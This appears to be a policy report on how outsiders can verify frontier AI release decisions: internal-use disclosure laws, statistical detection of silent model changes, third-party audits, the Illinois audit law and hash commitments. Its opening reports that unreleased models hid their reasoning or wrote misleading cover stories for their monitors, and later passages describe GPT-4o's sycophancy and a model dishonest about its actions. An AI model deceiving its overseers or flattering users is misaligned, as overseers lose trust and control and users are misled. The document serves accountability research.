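On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. They also said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. According to these sources, the most advanced models had sometimes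 hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Outsiders know about this delay and OpenAI's pauses in training Astra only because the companies disclosed them.

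There is good public evidence that the stronger models exist. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of mathematical results. The claim that the companies struggle to control these models rests on anonymous accounts, which outsiders can't check without the test results. Still, the accounts come from two dozen sources, which is a large number, and neither company disputed them in its statement.

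A company that kept its best model in-house permanently could comply with almost any promise about staged release, because the conditions would never be triggered. Outsiders might praise its restraint, but its reasons could be commercial. Delaney and colleagues warned in April that companies may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. A withheld model is therefore weak evidence of caution unless the company also says how it is using the model itself.

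### What companies must report about internal use

California's SB 53 covers internal use, but the public sees little of what companies report about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Companies submit these summaries confidentially through a portal linked from the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which is run by the state's emergency services office (Cal OES).

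| Document under SB 53 | Does it cover internal use? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework | Yes, it must explain how the company manages the risks | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | Not until a third party gets access | The public |
| Regular summary of internal-use risk assessments | Yes | State staff who need to know |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Yes, and it must note any link to internal use | State officials, who may pass it on |
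| The state's annual report on incidents | Only where there was an incident | The legislature and governor, in anonymised form |

The legal text on CounselStack exempts the summaries from California's public records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by request. The clause that allows the state to pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature doesn't mention the summaries. The first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but it will combine incidents from different companies without naming the companies.

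State officials may not learn much either, because they receive summaries without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for them to verify what a company writes. SB 53 also calls for companies to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but doesn't define the word. A few researchers might start by experimenting with a model, and the whole company might gradually come to rely on it, with no clear date when extensive use began.

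New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical provisions on internal use. It also makes large developers register with the state, though they don't have to list their internal models. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report that covers how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but only when they put the model on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly get the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents.

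Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because details of who can access a model and how the company monitors them would help a dishonest employee steal it. Delaney and colleagues would keep such details in a confidential annex, but they consider reports of misbehaviour by the models more suitable for a public summary. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing roughly how many employees have access, how long models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A company could also publish the date of first internal use with almost no downside, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

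### Model names in product code

Without such disclosures, people look for other signs of unannounced models, such as a model's name in the code of an app or website. If the code is genuine, somebody at the company expected to need that name, but it could be a placeholder, an internal test or an option meant for a few partners. Even if the company is preparing a release, it may cancel it. If someone had found GPT-6.1 Astra's name in ChatGPT's code before OpenAI cancelled the model, the name would have been evidence of a real plan, but the release never happened.

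A leaked model name gives no information about safety tests, because engineers can prepare a product while testers are still working, and the company may still be willing to cancel it. A saved copy of the code is most useful if the company later claims that it had not begun preparing a launch by the date the copy was saved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can also change a model after releasing it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o under the same name. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

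OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said that automated tests had generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI launched the update because it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

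OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the testers' warning, which outsiders could hardly have discovered otherwise. But according to the same post, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it describes its safety testing in system cards only for "big new launches". By April 2025, the model had therefore changed several times since its original card was written.

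OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. In its post, it promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models whether "subtle" or not, but near the end it wrote only that it would "try to communicate even subtle changes that can meaningfully change" how people use ChatGPT. An outsider could show that OpenAI had broken the first promise by finding one unannounced update, but under the second, OpenAI could answer that it had tried or that the change wasn't meaningful.

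It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when trials with users go well. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not always honest about its actions, fits that commitment.

Companies don't always intend the changes their users experience. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, though at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

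### Testing whether a model has changed

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by asking a model the same question many times and comparing the answers with an earlier batch. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't show that the model has changed. But if the model and its settings are the same, each answer should appear about as often as it did before.

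Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 times to pick a colour, and it picks blue 600 times. A month later it picks blue 520 times out of 1,000. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the true rate comes from combining the batches, which gives 1,120 out of 2,000, or 56%. The standard error, a measure of how far apart two such batches typically fall by chance, is then

√(0.56 × 0.44 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022.

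The observed difference is 0.08, or about 3.6 standard errors. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 3,000 comparisons, so the tester can be fairly confident that something changed. With only 100 answers in each batch, the same percentages would be 1.1 standard errors apart, which is too small a gap to suggest a change.

The test doesn't show what changed. The company may have retrained the model, compressed it to save money, given it new hidden instructions or moved it to different hardware. The test also doesn't show whether anyone checked the new version for safety, because a checked update can change the answers as much as an unchecked one.

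Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Repeating this comparison every hour for a year, with new answers each time, would produce about three on average even if the model never changed. Researchers therefore set stricter thresholds. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests for a model. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. They counted a change only when a measure based on these probabilities rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and was also large in absolute terms. The probabilities carry much more information than the words alone, so hourly checks cost only about $0.14 a year per endpoint at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

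In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were to models with public weights, which many companies host, so most had nothing to do with the original developer's release decisions. When they asked some of the providers about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is mildly good evidence that OpenAI keeps the versions it sells to software developers stable, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT, where the GPT-4o update appeared.

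Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers, reveal these probabilities. The 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues works without them. It uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that a tiny change to the model tips it towards one. Over 23 days, this method flagged lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog directly confirmed one, showing that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different, newer one.

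Telling a new model from new settings is harder. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to catch resellers who secretly substitute a cheaper model. The test compares a reseller's answers to simple multiple-choice questions, much like the colour example, with answers from a trusted source. With five questions and 250 requests, costing less than five cents, it detected most complete substitutions among 16 models. But for some models, even a minor change of settings triggered it when the model was the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) likewise found large differences between providers of nominally the same model.

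A provider could also try to cheat by recognising the test questions and answering them with the old model. Testers could expose this by varying their questions, and being caught cheating would look worse than an unannounced update.

All these methods need a sample from before the change, and few users think to save one. *You've Changed* (2025) suggests that developers share the work through community-run observatories. Outside evaluators could also record a model's answers during their testing window so that others could repeat the questions after launch. With enough answers, a close match would be good evidence that customers had received the version the evaluators tested, which was the point in dispute over o3's checkpoints. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because companies often add instructions and filters just before a launch, but it would give outsiders a specific question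 to ask the company.

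## Independent audits of release decisions

An outsider who notices that a model's answers have changed can only ask the company why, while an independent auditor with access to the company's internal records could look up the reason. Those records probably contain most of what outsiders have struggled to establish about disputed releases: which version the testers had, which safeguards were running on release day, who approved the release and what objections they heard beforehand.

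The dispute over o3, for instance, was about whether the tested checkpoints were close enough to the launched model, and an auditor could run the same tests on both. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could read the material OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group received before the launch to see whether it included a report on misalignment.

Establishing which safeguards were running is harder, because the company itself may be wrong about that. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its past rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The gap probably spanned several launches, and if asked about its filters during those months, the company might have given a wrong answer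 in good faith.

### Compliance reviews

A compliance review is an outside check of whether a company followed its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish it from an adequacy review, which evaluates whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. They avoid the word "audit" because audits usually test compliance with a law and follow more formal procedures.

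Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could audit release decisions, and each lacks something. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance and keep secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the technology but had never done a compliance review. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, but legal privilege may keep their findings confidential, which helps the company more than the public. The researchers therefore suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator.

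The reviewer's evidence can include organisation charts, board minutes, approval emails, staff interviews and system logs. Charts and minutes alone can show who was supposed to approve a release, but may not show whether they saw the test results first. The reviewer can also turn a vague promise into yes-or-no checks. If a company promises to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe) accurate after release, the reviewer might check whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether staff meet to review it after each launch.

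Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluator | Accounting firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes, public statements | Also internal documents and staff interviews | Also daily operations, system logs and technical tests |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
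| If the company broke its rules | No delay to any launch | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

The minimalist package would be nearly useless for checking a release, because it would show only that an accountant had carried out a review. Homewood and colleagues offer it as a first step that leading companies could take now. None of the packages ties a review to a launch. The researchers considered this and saw an advantage in having staff on their best behaviour when the risk is highest, but they expected companies to resist a review that could delay a product.

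Reviews may help even before anyone publishes a result. Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell an auditor about problems they have not reported to senior managers. But employees may also say less, because they fear retaliation or because a written record of a known danger could later help prove negligence. Reviews also take up staff time and create another way for secrets to leak. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties of all kinds at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A wrong result can also damage a company that followed its rules or reassure the public about one that didn't.

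### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits, which would check a company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They would also cover models in internal use, security and how the company makes decisions. Several of the contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that companies could hire as auditors, so they have a stake in the proposal.

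They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; limited internal information | Glaring problems with one system | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
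| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings; test logs; decision records; interviews | Carelessness; selective use of test results; practice that departs from policy | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
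| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with some investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027 with much more investment. They recommended AAL-1 for every frontier company and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The cost estimates are rough.

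They also want audit findings to expire. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse if any of them changed significantly. A certificate from GPT-4o's original launch, for example, would probably have lapsed long before the sycophantic update of April 2025.

### Did access widen only after the safeguards passed?

If a company promises to release a model to the public only after its filters pass their tests, an auditor would need five records to check whether it kept that promise.

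| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| The release condition and required scores, in a dated copy from before the tests | What counted as passing |
| All test results, including failures, with the exact versions of the model and filters | Whether the filters passed, and which ones |
| The approval, with the time, the names and any objections | Whether the approvers had the results when they decided |
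| Access logs for each group of users | When access actually widened |
| The settings of the live filters from release day onwards | Whether customers got the safeguards that had passed |

The company kept its promise if the dates show that it first set the condition for release, the model then passed, the company then approved the release, and users got access last. The filters on the live model must also match the ones that were tested.

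An AAL-1 audit would not be enough, because the auditors could test whether the filters withstand attack but would mostly have to take the company's word for the order of events. AAL-2 should be enough in most cases. Auditors at that level read release checklists and decision records, interview staff about what happened in practice and repeat a sample of the company's tests. They also compare the audited model statistically with the one customers are using, as outsiders do to detect unannounced changes, but with better access. Brundage and colleagues give, as an example of an AAL-2 finding, that auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

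That finding would still depend on the company being honest. An AAL-2 audit might not catch a company that backdated an approval or deleted a failed test. To catch this reliably, auditors would need AAL-3, at which they review major decisions as the company makes them. An AAL-2 audit could also miss a fault like Anthropic's classifier gap if nobody sampled the affected part of the system, so auditors should check the live filter settings in every release audit.

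Another difficulty is that an AAL-2 audit takes months. An auditor who started from scratch when OpenAI first warned about Astra, or when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would probably not have finished before Astra or Fable 5 was released. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year, and do a shorter review when there is a release or serious incident. An auditor who already knew the company might finish the shorter review in a few weeks.

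Auditors also can't confirm that a model passed if the company never decided what counted as passing. The companies published no required score in advance for Astra or Fable 5, but an auditor could at least find out whether they had set one privately.

### What companies do now

Anthropic has the clearest commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The clause doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result or naming the reviewer, and it sets no consequence for failing, so it would allow anything from the minimalist package to a quite thorough review.

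Anthropic's October 2024 account of its first year under the policy suggests what a review might find. The company said that, besides missing its testing deadline, it had run some evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but they matter for the choice of reviewer. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and an accountant checking that the test took place would probably not notice the weakness.

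METR has published a different kind of review, which examines whether Anthropic's arguments about risk are sound. In March 2026, METR found the evidence in the report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk mostly clear but questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. METR (2026) was more critical of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which it reviewed in May, three months after customers began using Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued there that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

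These reviews show that an outsider can see confidential material and still publicly disagree with the company. They don't establish whether Anthropic carried out its pre-launch steps in the right order, because METR was not asking that.

Other companies have also agreed to reviews by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks from companies' internal use of AI. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. So leading companies will accept fairly deep outside scrutiny, at least when it is voluntary.

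Few AI companies have committed to outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In May 2025, 12 companies had such frameworks, and Homewood and colleagues named only Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, as having committed to these reviews. OpenAI had committed to outside audits of its security controls, which protect models from theft but have little to do with whether a launch met the company's conditions for release.

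Certificates are a weaker substitute for independent audits of release decisions. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It is useful that an assessor has checked the management system before granting such a certificate, but a customer can't infer from the certificate that the company followed its release conditions for a particular model.

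Anthropic already has better terms for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports than for its yearly compliance review. The people reviewing the Risk Reports must have no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. They may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. If Anthropic used the same terms for the compliance review, outsiders could learn whether it had kept its procedural promises.

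### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. California and New York do not require them, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315 before it became law in July 2026, requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later.

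The auditor checks whether the company obeyed the section of the act that requires it to follow its own safety framework, publish a report with each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit report must state whether the company "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority to do the job. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the assessment of internal controls as a distinct part of the audit.

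The company must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to work on company premises and take no copies. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The company makes the redactions itself, but must describe and justify them as far as confidentiality allows. A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

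The audits should help with some release disputes. A framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, so an auditor could check whether that review took place, even for a model the public has never heard of.

The audits may miss the promises that outsiders care about most. Anthropic treats its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document that satisfies California law, and calls its separate Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. If both companies do the same in Illinois, the auditor may have no duty to check the voluntary documents, including the OpenAI document that calls for halting development at the Critical level. A statement like Anthropic's in April 2026, that it would first try new safeguards on an Opus model, would also fall outside the audit unless it was misleading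 when the company made it.

The act also doesn't specify how deep an audit must go. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but people are still working these out for frontier AI. One auditor might spend months reading decision records while another relies largely on interviews with managers, and both might think they had met the standard. Because audits are annual, the report on a January release might not come out until the following year.

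### Objections to audits

Companies usually pay their own auditors, and an auditor who gives a client a bad report may lose the client. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, as well as any financial interest between the two sides. Brundage and colleagues think a ban on result-dependent payment is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees is considered a threat to the firm's independence, but this limit may be hard to meet because there are so few frontier companies. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

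Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors have reputations to protect and that companies tend to choose well-regarded ones. METR's criticism in May partly supports this argument. METR is unpaid, but it depends on companies to keep inviting it, and it still published an unwelcome conclusion. One case isn't enough to settle the matter, though. A simple improvement would be for someone other than management to approve the auditor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already approves reviewers of Risk Reports, whereas Illinois leaves the choice of auditor to the company.

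Companies also object that their records contain secrets, from training methods to weaknesses in their defences. This is a good reason not to publish the records, but it hardly justifies withholding them from an auditor. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. Companies planning a merger routinely let small teams read each other's secrets under strict controls, and AI companies could give auditors similar access.

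Without an independent audit, readers have to trust the company's choice of what to disclose. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was grateful for the alarming details that Anthropic disclosed in August. He called the report a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An auditor could check for such omissions, though only the two highest assurance levels are meant to catch a company that hides things on purpose.

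A shortage of qualified auditors is a more practical problem. Homewood and colleagues rated no kind of firm highly for both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. Many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let recent employees of AI companies help with narrow technical questions. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

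The shortage of auditors may be manageable because there are so few companies to audit. Even if all 12 companies with frameworks in 2025 needed a yearly audit, a dozen good teams could do the work. The fees are affordable too, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the Illinois audit. But the best candidates for this work are often the people who already test models before launch, so more audits could mean less testing unless the field grows.

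A competent, independent auditor may confirm that a company followed its procedure even when the procedure did not control the risk. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to safety frameworks suggest that this is a real danger. For example, a compliance reviewer would check whether Anthropic's February Risk Report covered the right models and whether the chief executive had approved it. The report could meet both requirements even if METR is right that one of its main conclusions lacked support.

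This is a reason to have both kinds of review. Experts may disagree for years about whether a risk is acceptable, but a reviewer can check the records to see whether an executive approved a launch before the test results arrived. A compliance review can also expose weak rules before they cause trouble if reviewers list every promise too vague to check, as Homewood and colleagues suggest. A 2025 review of OpenAI's framework might have exposed the ambiguity about misalignment safeguards before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex.

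## Promises and laws that outsiders could check

If a promise includes a trigger, an action, a date and something observable, outsiders can catch a company that opens a model early. But the company can still rewrite the promise shortly before it applies, as Anthropic did with a security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. It may also lose nothing if somebody catches it. A promise that outsiders can rely on therefore needs five parts:

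- a trigger, which settles which models and events the promise covers
- a minimum interval, or a condition that somebody can measure
- evidence that the company names in advance and publishes by a set date
- a rule for changing the promise
- a consequence for breaking it

Some of Anthropic's goals come close to being promises that outsiders could check. In February 2026 it set out to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal's original wording, the target date of 1 January 2027 and the planned evidence, a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October and moved it to this archive on 19 October, so readers can compare the result with the promise. But Anthropic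 itself judged the result, and the goal included no consequence for missing the date.

### Anthropic's April statement, rewritten

Anthropic's April 2026 statement on Mythos Preview, which Willison copied that day, named one observable step, trying new safeguards on an Opus model. It left almost everything else open. A stricter version might have read:

> This promise covers Mythos Preview and any later model that, without safeguards, writes a working exploit in at least half its attempts on our Firefox test. We will not open such a model to ordinary customers until our automated attacker completes no more than 10% of its hacking tasks against the final filters, and the UK AI Security Institute has had the final model and filters for 30 days. On release day we will publish the attacker's results and the institute's own summary, including the date it got access. We will announce any change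 to these terms 30 days before it takes effect, showing the old and new wording. If we open access early, we will withdraw it within two days, and our Long-Term Benefit Trust will publish an explanation.

The thresholds and waiting times are invented, but the tests are Anthropic's. Anthropic had a Firefox test by April, when it reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 only two in several hundred attempts. The automated attacker test appears in the June system card, so Anthropic might have had to name a different test in April.

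| Part | April statement | Rewritten version | What an outsider could have checked in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One named model | Any model that scores 50% or more on the Firefox test | The promise covered Fable 5, because the model behind it scored 88.4% |
| Condition | "Make progress" on safeguards | At most 10% for the attacker; 30 days for the institute | The attacker scored 5%, which met the first condition |
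| Evidence | None named | Test results and the institute's dated summary | Whether the institute had the final filters by 10 May |
| Changes | No rule | 30 days' notice | Whether Anthropic had announced new terms by 10 May |
| Consequence | None | Withdrawal within two days and an explanation | Whether customers still had Fable 5 on 11 June |

The trigger matters most, because the April statement did not cover successors such as Fable 5. The 30-day condition would probably have delayed the launch, since the institute was still testing on release day. Anthropic could have decided in May that 30 days was too long, but it would have had to announce this while people could still object.

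If a company knows which attacks a named test will use, it can tune its filters to stop those attacks and little else. Publishing the tasks would also help real attackers. An outside laboratory could keep the tasks secret until after the release, but readers would then need a way to know that nobody had changed the tasks or the pass mark after the results came in.

### How a hash commitment works

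A *hash function* is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same one. A company, or its outside laboratory, could use this to fix a test plan in advance without revealing it:

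1. It writes the plan, including the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the settings and the pass mark.
2. It adds a long random value to the file.
3. It runs the whole file through SHA-256.
4. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere it cannot edit later, such as a newspaper or an independent timestamping service.
5. It carries out the tests and decides whether to release the model.
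6. It publishes the plan and the random value.
7. Anyone can run the file through SHA-256 and check that the fingerprint matches the one from step 4.

The random value stops people from guessing the plan. Suppose a company always uses the same template and changes only the pass mark, a whole number from 0% to 100%. Without the random value, a competitor could make all 101 versions of the file, calculate their fingerprints in well under a second and see which matched. With 256 random bits added, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible files for each pass mark, which is too many to try.

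The fingerprint also stops the company from swapping plans. To cheat, it would need a strict plan and a lenient plan with the same fingerprint. Finding such a pair would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with the best known general method, or around ten trillion years for a computer making a billion billion attempts per second.

A match proves that the plan existed in exactly that form when the company published its fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the plan was any good, since a company can set a pass mark that any model would reach, or that it was the company's only plan. A company could publish fingerprints of 20 different plans and later reveal only the one that suits its results, so readers should insist that it label each fingerprint and eventually reveal every plan. It could also refuse to reveal an embarrassing plan, unless it had left a copy with an auditor.

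The match also doesn't show that the company followed the plan. The company might run the tests six times and report the best run, which only someone with access to the test logs could discover. Still, if OpenAI had published a fingerprint of its required scores on 7 August 2026, readers could have compared Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreaks with a figure OpenAI had chosen before it knew the final result.

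The plan has to be detailed, because small choices can change a score. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports left out at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. A company that fixed its pass mark but not its test settings could keep changing the settings until the model passed. The researchers' reporting format leaves commitments made before a test to preregistration, the practice of filing a study plan before collecting data.

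Hash commitments are old and easy to compute, but this is a bad time to rely on cryptography without checking it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade of cryptographic standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies have not named the affected algorithms. A cautious company could publish hashes from two unrelated functions, so that the commitment would still bind it if one failed.

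### Signed logs and hardware checks

A company could keep a signed release log to show when it widened access. Whenever it changed a model, the model's filters or the groups allowed to use it, the company would add an entry with the time, fingerprints of the model and filter settings, and a digital signature. Each entry would also include the previous entry's fingerprint, so the company could not alter an old entry without changing all the later ones, which anyone who had saved the latest fingerprint would notice.

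Organisations that issue security certificates for websites have recorded them in similar public logs for years, and major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing AI model files in 2025. The main work left for AI companies is to agree on what a log entry should contain. A company could still leave a model's early opening out of its log, but a customer with a dated record of using the model could expose the omission.

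*Hardware attestation* is meant to show that the model in the log is the one customers are using. Some processors contain a secret key tied to the manufacturer. The processor takes a fingerprint of the software it loads, which can include the model's weights, and signs the fingerprint with that key. A customer's device can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with one that an outside evaluator has published, while the weights stay secret.

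Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. The phone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has listed in a public log. Apple built the system to protect privacy, though, and proving that a model passed its safety tests is harder because the company being checked owns the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors using physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware checks for their highest level of audit, which was not yet feasible in January 2026. Companies could start keeping signed logs now, but attestation that would catch a company determined to cheat still needs research.

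### Comparing the legal routes

These tools are all voluntary, but a law can require a company to report to someone. California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, and Illinois will add an audit requirement in 2028. The table compares the other main routes as of 5 December 2026, along with California's protection for employees who report problems.

| Route | What is reported | To whom | Does the public see it? | Can it delay a release? | In force? |
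|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | The public (framework); the state (incidents) | The framework, with redactions | Only through the company's own framework | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Report on each model's risks and safeguards; serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Summaries, in some cases | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable; regulators can also restrict a model | Yes, for companies that signed |
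| California's whistleblower protection | Dangers and breaches that employees notice | State or federal authorities, or managers | Only if someone publishes it | Not directly | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Results from independent evaluators | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Not specified in summaries of the bill | Yes, release needs approval | No |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Results from independent evaluators | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Model cards, in the July version | Yes, the government could block a model | No |
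| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks and incidents; government evaluators test models themselves | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Partly | Yes, the Commerce Secretary could block a model | No |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Imminent risks, within 72 hours of an evaluation | The Commerce Department | Not specified in summaries of the bill | Only if a federal court agrees | No |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments; serious incidents | Government and evaluators inside the company | Serious incidents | Yes, the government could block a model | No |

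#### New York and the European Union

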